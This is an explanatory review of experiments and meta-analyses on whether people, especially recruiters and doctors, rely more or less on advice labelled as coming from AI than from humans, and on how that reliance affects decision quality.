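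A second experiment gives better evidence of a gap between trust and compliance within individuals. Lacroux and Martin Lacroux (2023), in *Recruiters' Behaviors Faced with Dual (AI and human) Recommendations in Personnel Selection*, gave 746 professionals one recommendation from a human and another from an algorithm. The recommendations varied in quality and in whether they agreed, according to Martin-Lacroux and Lacroux's French account of the experiment, *Faire confiance à l'humain mais suivre l'IA ?* ("Trust the human but follow the AI?"). Recruiters complied more with the algorithm but reported more trust in the human expert. Because each recruiter saw both recommendations, differences between groups of people can't explain the result, but differences in the recommendations' wording and format could.

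### The same advice under two names

A German study, *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to isolating the effect of the label. Participants judged whether each of 16 applicants was suitable to head quality management at a car company. They had a list of selection criteria, two practice résumés with feedback, and at most 45 seconds for each two-page résumé. Half of the applicants met the criteria.

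Some participants read that a colleague, Julia Schmid, had screened the résumés first, while others read that recruiting software called AI-Hire had. The descriptions were well matched, with both the colleague and the software new to the company. Both sources gave the same kind of verdict on each résumé and were right 75% of the time. A control group got no advice.

The researchers ran the experiment first with 370 students and then with 242 HR employees. The average share of correct decisions barely changed with the source:

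| Participants | No advice | Advice from a colleague | Advice from an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 68.2% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| HR employees | 68.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% |

Students did slightly better with the colleague's advice, but this difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for traits such as their attitude to AI. Among HR employees, the source had no detectable effect on accuracy, confidence, or combined ratings of the advice's trustworthiness and usefulness. They rated the colleague's advice 0.25 points lower than the AI's on a seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore did not find the higher trust in humans that the French recruiters reported.

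This isn't because people ignored the advice. HR employees were right 71.4% of the time after right advice and 55.9% after wrong advice.

The study is also precise enough to cast some doubt on the size of the French result. In the French experiment, the odds of choosing the suitable applicant after bad advice were 1.86 times as high with the expert as with the algorithm. Among the German HR employees, the odds of a correct decision after wrong advice were 1.14 times as high with the colleague as with the AI (confidence interval about 0.8 to 1.6). But the French estimate also has a wide margin of error, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other.

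In all three samples, French and German, the gap between decisions after good advice and decisions after bad advice was wider when the advice came from the AI. Among the German HR employees, the odds of a correct decision were 2.4 times as high after right advice as after wrong advice when it came from the AI, and 1.8 times as high when it came from the colleague. For students the figures were 2.3 and 1.9. The difference between AI and human advice isn't significant in any of the samples, so a larger experiment is needed to find out whether the effect is real.

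The German task also suited an algorithm better than much of recruitment does, because participants checked résumés against explicit criteria, with a right answer for each. The HR employees were 27 on average and had about three years of HR experience. Older recruiters making a looser judgement about who would fit the job might respond to the label differently. Like the French experiment, this one had no unlabelled condition.

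### Choosing between a human and an algorithm on the same screen

In *Recruiters prefer expert recommendations over digital hiring algorithm*, Oberst, De Quintana and colleagues (2020) asked 135 recruitment professionals to make 20 choices about hiring a pharmacologist. The candidates differed in their algorithm score, in how strongly a co-worker recommended them, and in gender. The researchers used choice-based conjoint analysis to work out from the choices how much each attribute counted.

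Recruiters were willing to accept a lower algorithm score if the co-worker gave the strongest possible recommendation. Oberst and colleagues took this as a preference for the co-worker's advice. But the size of such a preference depends on the scales. A recruiter may learn more from a top recommendation than from a few extra points on a score, regardless of who or what produced each. The choices were also hypothetical, so the recruiters didn't have to hire or work with the pharmacologist they chose.

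Seeing the two advisers together may itself encourage people to favor one over the other. In *Algorithms as advisors in the future of the workplace*, Tatlidil, Bugbee and colleagues tested this in three online experiments with ordinary participants. A typical scenario described a team's skills and hobbies and an applicant who was good at critical reading and enjoyed programming video games. Participants rated how likely they were to hire the applicant. In the first experiment, with 320 people, an HR employee and an algorithm always gave opposite recommendations. The second, with 316 people, also used opposite recommendations, but the decision was whether to assign an existing employee to a team.

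In both experiments, people's ratings were closer to the human's recommendation than to the algorithm's. In a third experiment, 400 people each saw only one adviser, and this preference was no longer detectable, although participants still said they trusted the human more. Tatlidil and colleagues infer that algorithm aversion may disappear when people aren't explicitly comparing the two advisers.

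That makes sense, because even a slight preference can settle the matter when two advisers disagree, whereas with only one adviser the participant's own opinion can outweigh it. The evidence is modest, though, because the third experiment spread its 400 people over eight groups, and finding an effect in one experiment but not in another doesn't show that the effect differs between them.

In the French follow-up, professionals saw a human's and an algorithm's recommendations together and complied more with the algorithm's. Showing the two side by side therefore doesn't reliably lead people to favour the human's, and the kind of participant and the form of the advice may matter more than the presentation.

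In Tatlidil and colleagues' study, fewer than 6% of participants leaned against the hire or assignment before seeing any advice. When an adviser recommended going ahead, participants who had already been keener on the idea generally trusted that adviser more, whether it was the human or the algorithm. Trust ratings collected after a decision may therefore partly reflect agreement, since a recruiter may call the software trustworthy simply because it picked the same applicant.

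### Keeping the decision or handing it to an algorithm

Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, studied a different choice, whether to make hiring decisions oneself or let an algorithm make them. They recruited 754 Americans online to play managers. Each saw 20 pairs of workers and chose the one they expected to do better at a job task, using the workers' gender and their scores on two earlier tasks, solving pattern puzzles and counting zeros. Managers earned £2 if a randomly selected choice was right.

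After making their choices, managers could keep them or hand all the decisions to an algorithm trained on data from at least 200 workers. Only 34.1% chose the algorithm, although it picked the better worker 66.9% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the managers.

The researchers call this algorithm aversion, but only in the broader sense of the term, because no manager could hand the decisions to a human expert instead. Managers might have refused that too, because they trusted their own judgement or wanted to stay in control.

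Two further groups help to separate these explanations. Learning how many of their own 20 choices had been right changed managers' behaviour, with 49.8% handing the decisions over. Among managers who instead saw the algorithm's formula, 32.2% did so, no more than in the original group.

Dargnies and colleagues attribute the effect of feedback to overconfidence. Managers guessed that they had made 11.5 correct choices on average, close to the true figure of 11.2, but some overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. Feedback had more effect on managers the more they had overrated themselves. This suggests that a recruiter's reluctance to use an accurate algorithm may have little to do with its being an algorithm.

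The same study did let the people playing workers choose whether a human or an algorithm would judge them. The algorithm was chosen by 46.7% of them, and this rose to 59.1% when it ignored gender. However, these workers wanted to be hired, and they tended to prefer whichever judge they thought would favour their own gender. A recruiter looking for the best applicant has no such reason to choose one source over the other.

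### Hiring experiments from 2025 and 2026

None of the hiring experiments from 2025 and 2026 described here gives recruiters identical advice with and without an AI label, or repeats the comparison between an AI and a human expert. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) showed 410 HR managers in Germany an AI dashboard with different kinds of explanation. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, recommends comparing people working alone with people who see an AI's prediction, with or without the evidence behind it. The review also covers studies of working systems, including one that followed a candidate recommender at the job site Jobindex over 17 months and 41,390 jobs.

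In one of these recent experiments, described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. According to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, even people who rated the AI as poor or unimportant shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions with severe bias. People with a low opinion of an AI can therefore still follow its recommendations. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so the same may be true of bad advice from people.

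Other new work studies applicants' use of AI rather than AI advice to recruiters. Qiu and Wang (2024) registered a trial at the University of Michigan, *The Impact of AI-assistance on Recruitment Judgment*, in which 250 evaluators would rate applicants for research assistant jobs. The trial would vary whether an AI had written the cover letter and whether the evaluator thought so. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, contains no results, but Wang's CV lists a 2025 manuscript by the pair, *Perceived AI Use and Hiring Penalties*. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments on cover letters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people.

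## Why knowing that advice comes from AI raises reliance in some tasks and lowers it in others

French recruiters said they trusted a human expert more than an algorithm, while German HR employees treated the two much alike. Results from other tasks vary even more, and an AI label can make people use the same advice more in one task and less in another. The main explanation is that people who read that advice comes from an AI guess how good an AI would be at the task, and rely on the advice accordingly.

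Suppose a recruiter has picked one of two applicants and the adviser recommends the other. Let *r* be how often the recruiter expects to be right, and *a* how often they expect the adviser to be right. If their mistakes are unrelated, then:

chance that the adviser is right = *a*(1 − *r*) / [*a*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *a*)]

Suppose a recruiter expects to be right 70% of the time and expects an adviser to be right 65% of the time. When they disagree, the recruiter should put the chance that the adviser is right at 44% and keep the first choice. If an AI label raises the adviser's expected accuracy to 80%, that chance becomes 63% and the recruiter should switch. In a task where people think AI is poor, the same label would lower the chance, making a switch less likely.

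The recruiter's opinion of their own ability matters just as much. A recruiter who expects to be right 85% of the time would give an 80% accurate adviser a 41% chance of being right when they disagree. That recruiter would override the AI even with no bias against algorithms.

### Whether people use advice, and how far they follow it

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested this explanation on four tasks. Online participants in the United States dated paintings, matched photographs to cities, spotted sarcasm in Reddit posts and guessed from census details whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. They answered on a slider before and after seeing advice. All the advice came from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, but half of the people receiving it read that it came from people and the other half read that it came from an AI.

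| Task | Who participants thought would do better | Used advice labelled human | Used advice labelled AI | Accuracy gain, human label | Accuracy gain, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating paintings | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |
| Identifying cities | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Guessing income | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Spotting sarcasm | Average person | 39.8% | 34.0% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |

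In all four tasks, people used advice more often when its label named the source they thought was better. But when people did change their answers, the label made no detectable difference to how much weight they gave the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage model in which people first decide whether to use the advice (*activation*) and then how far to follow it (*integration*), with the label mainly affecting activation.

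In numbers, the model looks roughly like this:

average weight of advice = share of decisions in which people use it × average weight when they do

If recruiters move 60% of the way towards a score whenever they use it, and an AI label raises the share of decisions in which they use it from 46% to 52%, the average weight they give the score across all decisions rises from 0.28 to 0.31.

Differences between individuals also fit this explanation. The odds of using advice rose by about 28% for each standard deviation of stronger belief in that kind of adviser, but the belief had almost no relation to how far people changed their answers. Once the analysis included these beliefs, the label had no statistically significant effect of its own.

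The researchers measured these beliefs but did not assign them, so something else, such as general comfort with computers, could have influenced both the beliefs and the use of advice. They also asked about beliefs after the tasks, though a small group who answered both before and after showed no systematic change. The relationship was similar in the United Kingdom but weaker in Asia, where it wasn't statistically significant. Only one of the four tasks, the sarcasm task, favoured humans, so the contrast between tasks depends heavily on that one.

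In a fifth experiment, 37 dermatologists said whether they would biopsy skin lesions. They used advice labelled AI in 29.7% of cases and advice labelled human in 29.8%, and their accuracy improved by about six points with either label. More experienced dermatologists used advice less often. The sample is small, and the human adviser was a stranger, whereas doctors usually get second opinions from colleagues they know.

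In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024, revised 2026) found a less clear division between the two stages. Students estimated how much of a news article a human had written, then saw an estimate from ChatGPT, other students or linguists. The source and the students' beliefs about it were related both to whether they used the advice and to how much they changed their estimates. Unlike Vodrahalli's participants, the students saw each adviser's real estimates, so some of the difference may come from the advice itself.

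### Before and after people see an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known evidence of algorithm aversion comes from a selection task. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played admissions officers for an MBA programme. They read the files of real past applicants and forecast how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. Before making ten paid forecasts, participants chose whether their own answers or the model's would determine their earnings.

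Before people chose between the model's forecasts and their own, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, another made 15 forecasts and learned how they turned out, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people with no experience of it and 2.49 among those who had only seen its forecasts and results. People's confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

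Yet the model was clearly better at forecasting the students' actual success, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.16 for the participants. Across five studies, including some on airline traffic, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

People reasonably lose some confidence in an adviser after seeing it make mistakes, because mistakes are evidence about ability. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence faster when an algorithm errs than when a human makes the same mistake. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) ran two experiments with 1,199 people to examine whether this harsher judgement depends on who conventionally makes the decision.

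Beliefs about accuracy may not fully explain reliance. Most of Dietvorst's participants who reported equal confidence in the model and the human still bet on the human. They may have preferred their own judgement, or disliked choosing an algorithm even when they thought it was just as good. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) distinguishes such a dislike from beliefs about ability. In an online experiment where people evaluated answers to economic questions, Antoniou found no systematic preference for answers from humans.

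Four years after Dietvorst's paper, Logg and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. Besides the weight-guessing experiment, they asked people to forecast the chart positions of songs and to predict how attractive one stranger would find another. People gave advice about songs an average weight of 0.37 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.21 when they thought it came from other people. For attraction, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. When 119 researchers read the materials for the attraction experiment, they predicted, on average, that people would prefer human advice.

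Logg and colleagues explain that the two sets of findings are compatible because their participants, like Dietvorst's control groups, had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People's choices also depended on whose estimate was the alternative. In another experiment, 88% of people chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

Even people who prefer algorithmic advice may use too little of it. Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm had combined the estimates of 314 people, and others that the advice came from one person picked at random from those 314. On average, participants gave the advice a weight of 0.34 when told it came from the algorithm and 0.24 when told it came from one person. The most accurate weights would have been about 1 and 0.5, so the group that relied more on the advice was also further from the ideal.

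Recruiters may rely on the software at first, as Logg's participants did, and then rely on it less after seeing it make mistakes, as Dietvorst's did. But while they can see when a recommended applicant does badly in the job, they usually can't see when an applicant the firm rejected on the AI's advice would have done well. They could therefore lose confidence in a good system without seeing enough results to judge it.

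### Experienced professionals

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security and whose jobs involved more forecasting. Both groups guessed a man's weight and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The online participants relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people, while the professionals relied little on either.

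Discounting the advice made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled human, but the professionals did worse than the other group when it was labelled algorithmic. That finding is fragile because it rests on only three events, and the advice on one of them was poor, giving a 12% chance to sanctions over a cyberattack that were in fact imposed within the period. The evidence that the professionals discounted the advice is stronger. They discounted human advice too, so the reason looks more like confidence in their own judgement than a dislike of algorithms.

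Doctors responded differently. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the participants read that it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

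Radiologists rated the quality of the advice about half a point lower when they thought an AI had produced it. The other doctors' ratings didn't differ reliably. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI didn't significantly change either group's diagnostic accuracy, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

The accuracy of the advice mattered far more. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors did about 38% better. More than a quarter of the radiologists misdiagnosed both cases that came with inaccurate advice, as did 42% of the other doctors. The doctors saw the advice from the start, so they might have made some of these errors without it.

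As with the French recruiters, a lower opinion of AI advice did not protect the radiologists from its mistakes. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or that the ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists thought. Another possible explanation, based on the two-stage model, is that a radiologist may think less of an adviser and still consider it good enough to use.

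A follow-up produced nearly the reverse pattern. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 222 doctors only correct advice. Doctors rated the advice almost the same whether it was labelled as AI or human, with a difference of 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, although according to the abstract they rated AI advice higher. But when the X-rays had no markings to show where the problem was, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about twice as high with the AI label. Neither radiologists nor the other doctors showed a significant difference when analysed separately. Since all the advice was correct, the experiment can't show whether the AI label would also have led more doctors to follow bad advice.

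### What hundreds of comparisons show together

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to look for a pattern in the mixed findings. They propose that people consider whether AI is more capable than a human at a task and whether the task needs personal treatment. They predict that people will appreciate AI only when they think it is more capable and personal treatment is unnecessary.

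The pooled results fit this prediction. Under those two conditions, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations (*d* = 0.27). In all other cases, they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation*, sorting the tasks by how much logic or emotion they involve did not separate the cases where people preferred AI from those where they preferred humans in this way.

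Results vary widely around these averages. Even for the tasks that favoured AI, the supplement gives an 80% prediction interval from −0.14 to 0.67 after removing outliers. About four in five new studies of that kind should fall in this range, and some would find slight aversion. The beliefs in the analysis also came from coders who rated each task, not from the experiments' participants. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked participants directly, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

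The pool also extends well beyond advice to decision-makers. It includes studies of self-driving cars, restaurants and computer-written news, and the studies cover attitudes as well as behaviour. Judging by their titles, most of the hiring studies are about applicants' reactions. Appreciation was stronger for attitudes than for behaviour, so the average for tasks that favour AI may overstate how much a label would raise actual reliance.

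Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from two decades of consumer research with 76,142 participants. On average, participants were mildly averse to AI (*d* = −0.21). The aversion was weaker in business and management than in areas such as transport and public safety, and it had almost disappeared in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, and Zehnle and colleagues conclude that resistance to AI often results from how researchers study it.

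The trend could arise without people changing their minds about the same thing, because an experiment on an early scoring formula and one on ChatGPT both count as studies of AI. The mix of tasks may also have changed. Beliefs can also become less favourable. In Fu and Hanaki's experiments, students relied on ChatGPT more than on linguists in the first round but less in a later one. The researchers attribute this reversal to changing beliefs about whether AI can detect AI-written text.

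Some pooled results also conflict. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots and other AI with a physical form, while Qin and colleagues report stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. Recruitment software has no body, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume that either set of averages holds in every case.

In a third meta-analysis, reported in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people who only evaluated content rated human and AI work about equally, but those who had to act on a recommendation generally preferred one from a human. That preference was weaker when the decision seemed remote or had little to do with them.

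The radiologists in Gaube's first experiment did the opposite, rating AI advice lower but making equally accurate diagnoses with it. One difference is that consumers choose a health plan for themselves, while radiologists make decisions about a patient.

### What the pooled results predict for hiring

On Qin and colleagues' view, the effect of an AI label should depend on how recruiters see their work. Jackson Lu uses hiring as an example when he describes the research in MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. A recruiter may think ranking résumés is impersonal and AI does it better, while applicants may feel that the same task calls for personal attention. On that view, an AI label should raise recruiters' reliance when they check qualifications and lower it when they judge whether someone would suit a team.

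The German experiment, with its explicit criteria for each résumé, is close to the first case, yet the label had no detectable effect. The French recruiters may have trusted the expert more because they thought choosing an HR manager required personal judgement, but assumptions like that could explain almost any result. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to ask recruiters beforehand how capable they think AI is at the task and how personal the task is, and then check whether their answers predict the effect of the label.

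Zehnle and colleagues' results suggest that recruiters today should show little aversion to hiring software, since it is a business application and the most recent studies find almost no aversion. But their evidence comes from consumers, who can usually ignore a poor recommendation with little consequence, while a recruiter may have to explain a bad hire.

The distinction between judging AI advice and acting on it doesn't clearly predict how much recruiters will rely on the advice, because they must act on it but their decisions affect someone else's future rather than their own. The distinction does suggest caution about product demonstrations, since managers who watch hiring software rank a few applicants are only evaluating it and may like it more than the recruiters who have to use its rankings.

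### Telling people how accurate the adviser is

If a label affects reliance by suggesting how good the advice is, it should matter less when people are told the accuracy directly. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, compared advice from algorithms, from human experts and from systems that combine the two, with and without information about accuracy. People expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. Accuracy information increased the use of advice from all three sources, and people relied more on the more accurate sources, whatever their type.

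An older synthesis, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), supports the same conclusion. Across 346 results from 17,296 people, information about the adviser that suggested the quality of the advice was the only characteristic that independently predicted how much weight people gave it.

Stating an adviser's accuracy does not always remove the effect of labeling it human or AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues told everyone in their four main experiments that the adviser was 80% accurate, whichever label it had. The label still changed the rate at which people used the advice by about six percentage points. Participants may have doubted the figure, or thought an adviser that was accurate overall would be weak on the particular painting or post in front of them.

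The researchers repeated the painting task with the same advice but a stated accuracy of 65% or 95%. When the stated accuracy had been 80%, people who thought their kind of adviser was better at the task were more likely to use its advice. At 65% this relationship disappeared, and at 95% the estimate was in the opposite direction. Stated accuracy may therefore change how people's existing beliefs affect their use of advice, but these results don't show those beliefs steadily mattering less as stated accuracy rises.

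An employer could tell recruiters that an AI picked the better of two applicants in 80 of 100 past cases, which is more informative than the label "AI recommendation". But the employer would need to know how both applicants would have performed to calculate that figure, and it usually hires only one. Even a correct figure is an average, so it could make recruiters more likely to follow the AI's bad recommendations as well as its good ones. Separate figures for different jobs or kinds of applicant would give recruiters some basis for deciding when to override the AI.

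## How changes in reliance affect the quality of hiring decisions

Recruiters who follow an accurate AI more often may not make better hires. Whether they do depends on which additional recommendations they accept, as the earlier example with 100 pairs of applicants showed, and on whether they keep reading the applications carefully.

Everyone making decisions in the studies below knew the advice came from an AI or an algorithm, so none of the studies tests the effect of disclosing an AI source. In most, researchers varied whether people saw the advice, how good it was, or how much of its reasoning they could read. In two workplace studies, recruiters and managers chose how much to use the advice.

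### Overruling a useful test

The largest body of evidence on overriding recommendations comes from real hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. An algorithm scored applicants green, yellow or red based on their answers to an online questionnaire. The firms encouraged managers to consider the score but let them hire whomever they preferred. The 2017 revision covers nearly 266,000 hires, including 91,000 that 445 managers made after testing began.

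These firms cared a lot about how long workers stayed, since they paid for training and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. Workers hired with the test stayed substantially longer than those hired without it. Among workers who left, those with green scores stayed 12 days longer than those with yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those with red. The test therefore gave managers useful information.

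Hoffman and colleagues measured overriding by counting what they call exceptions. A manager makes an exception by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant when a yellow or green one goes unhired. This can be a good decision, for instance if the yellow applicant was impressive in the interview. But managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even after the researchers accounted for the scores of the available applicants. Their workers should have stayed longer if managers made exceptions only for reasons like a strong interview.

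The researchers found no sign that these managers were choosing faster workers over loyal ones. Exceptions did not appear to be associated with higher output per hour among the hires with output data, about a quarter of the total.

Managers were not randomly assigned to override the test more or less often, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after all the green ones turned the job down would appear to have made an exception despite following the test. An unusually weak group of green applicants could also lead to both more exceptions and shorter stays. Hoffman and colleagues ran further analyses to limit these problems and concluded that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. Some exceptions may still have been wise, and banning all exceptions would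 prevent those too.

### Knowledge that only the recruiter has

Overriding an AI makes most sense when the recruiter has relevant information that the AI lacks. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, created this situation in an online game in which 1,083 people each made 25 hiring decisions. Players knew which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. A chart showed players how role and personality together determined who was a good applicant. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants.

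One version of the algorithm recommended hiring an applicant whenever at least half of all applicants with the same personality type were good. This is the best rule for an algorithm that decides alone. Another version excluded engineers from this calculation, because players could already see that every engineer was worth hiring. Its advice was therefore suited to the sales and communications applicants, whom players needed help judging.

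Players without advice made the right decision 69.5% of the time. With the first algorithm, they were right 76.2% of the time and went against its recommendation in 19.7% of decisions. With the second, they were right 81.6% of the time, even though they went against its recommendation more often, in 25.6% of decisions. Players often hired engineers the algorithm had recommended rejecting, and were right to do so. An employer that chose the algorithm people followed more often would have chosen the one that led to fewer right decisions.

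Players in the game could tell when to override the AI more easily than recruiters usually can, because recruiters seldom know so precisely what their software is missing. Players could see the chart throughout, and the researchers screened out about 35% of the people who started because they failed questions about the rules.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning affects how people use information the AI lacks. They asked 752 online participants to act as hiring managers and judge 40 applicants. For the first 20, participants saw scores for education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a score for personality fit, which represented what a manager might learn by meeting someone. A formula that gave fit the most weight determined which applicants were worth hiring. Participants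 were told that the AI never had the fit score.

Participants made a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation and again afterward. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a brief account of the AI's reasoning, and a third also saw an extensive account.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with AI, no fit score | Agreed with AI, fit score available | Rise in accuracy once the fit score was available |
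|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups sensibly agreed with the AI less once they had information it lacked. But people who saw the AI's reasoning still agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often than those who didn't, and the fit score improved their decisions less. Shortening the reasoning did not solve this. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to trust the AI too much and therefore neglect what only they knew.

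The last column of the table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A group's accuracy can rise by less because it ended lower or because it started higher. Chen and colleagues report that showing the reasoning modestly improved decisions in the first half, when the AI and the participants had the same information, so some of the difference between the groups may come from that better start. The higher agreement with the AI in the second half is clearer evidence that the reasoning persuaded people even when they knew what the AI had missed.

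Both hiring tasks also rest on the assumption that the human's extra knowledge is useful. In the experiment on reasoning, ignoring personality fit made decisions worse because the researchers had written a formula in which fit mattered most. The managers who overruled the job test may also have thought they had noticed something important about an applicant, but their hires left sooner. If a recruiter's impression of fit is mostly prejudice or noise, a display that leads the recruiter to ignore it could improve hiring.

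### Better advice and less effort

Recruiters who expect an AI to be right may also stop looking for information that would show when it is wrong. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that reviewers who see a score may try to confirm it instead of assessing the evidence themselves. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that this problem can get worse as the AI improves.

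A simplified version of the argument goes like this. Suppose that a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and that checking an application thoroughly guarantees a correct decision but costs the recruiter *C* in effort. If the AI's verdict has a probability *p* of being right, checking is worthwhile only when:

1 − *C* > *p*

Suppose *C* is 0.2. If the AI's verdict is 75% likely to be right, checking is worth 0.80 to the recruiter and following the AI is worth 0.75, so the recruiter checks and gets every decision right. If the verdict is 85% likely to be right, following it is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops checking. The more accurate AI leaves the recruiter better off but the employer worse off, because 15% of decisions are now wrong.

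Dell'Acqua acknowledges that real checking doesn't guarantee a correct decision. But the conflict remains whenever checking would improve accuracy by too little to be worth the recruiter's effort. Paying recruiters more for accuracy would reduce the conflict by making a correct decision worth more to them relative to that effort.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. The recruiters had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications used data from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so there was a right answer for each applicant.

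Some recruiters worked without AI, and others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. They practiced on 12 applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI's help, before the 32 that counted.

Recruiters with any kind of AI were more accurate on average than those without it, and those with the perfect AI did best. But recruiters with the 75% AI did better on average than those with the 85% AI. The 75% group also followed the advice less often and spent more time on each application.

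The evidence that the better AI reduced effort is stronger than the evidence that it led to more wrong decisions. When Dell'Acqua scored each interview decision only as right or wrong, the difference between the 75% and 85% groups was not statistically significant. The difference was significant on a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence. Dell'Acqua preregistered both measures.

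The two AIs were also different algorithms, so they may have made different kinds of mistakes, and the 85% AI's mistakes may have been harder for recruiters to spot. Dell'Acqua estimates that following the better AI more often reduced recruiters' accuracy. This estimate assumes that the choice of AI affected accuracy only through how often recruiters followed it, but the recommendations themselves also differed, and recruiters spent less time on the applications with the better AI.

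Most of the 75% AI's advantage came from experienced recruiters. They were more inclined to use their own judgement, which helped when the AI was often wrong. With the perfect AI, they did worse than less experienced recruiters because any disagreement with it was a mistake. Telling recruiters how accurate their software is may therefore change how carefully they read, and the effect may differ between new and experienced staff.

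### Adding an AI interview report

Some AI tools give recruiters information they would not otherwise have. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested an AI that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and writes a report rating each skill the job requires. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* is the latest version of their paper *Better Together*. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, the recruitment platform that developed the tool.

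The first of their two field experiments isolates the effect of showing recruiters the report from the AI interview. All 1,108 candidates, who were applying for four technical jobs, had completed that interview. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate to a recruiter who would see the report or to one who wouldn't. All the recruiters saw the résumé and an automated score for how well it matched the job, so even those without the report had some algorithmic help. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which group they came from.

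The second experiment changed the whole hiring process for one junior engineering job with 34,493 applicants. The researchers randomly sent some applications straight to a recruiter and asked the other applicants to take the AI interview first. Only a quarter of those invited completed it. Recruiters could have shortlisted the rest but in practice ignored them. The shortlist could therefore improve because of the report or because people willing to complete the interview were more motivated. Recruiters also saw whether each candidate had passed the interview, which gave them an easy way to filter thousands of applications.

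| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What differed | Whether the recruiter saw the AI report | Whether applicants had to take the AI interview |
| Shortlisted candidates | 140 | 70 |
| Passed the final interview, without AI report | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| Passed the final interview, with AI report | 46% | 54.3% |
| Difference (95% confidence interval) | 17.5 points (about 1 to 34) | 20.0 points (about −3 to 43) |

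The first experiment is reasonable evidence that the report helped, although the benefit could be anywhere from negligible to very large. The second estimate is larger but less certain, and its interval includes zero. Adjusting for the candidates' characteristics raises the estimates to 28.7 and 26.2 points. Because the researchers randomised candidates rather than recruiters, some of the difference between the groups could reflect the recruiters' skill.

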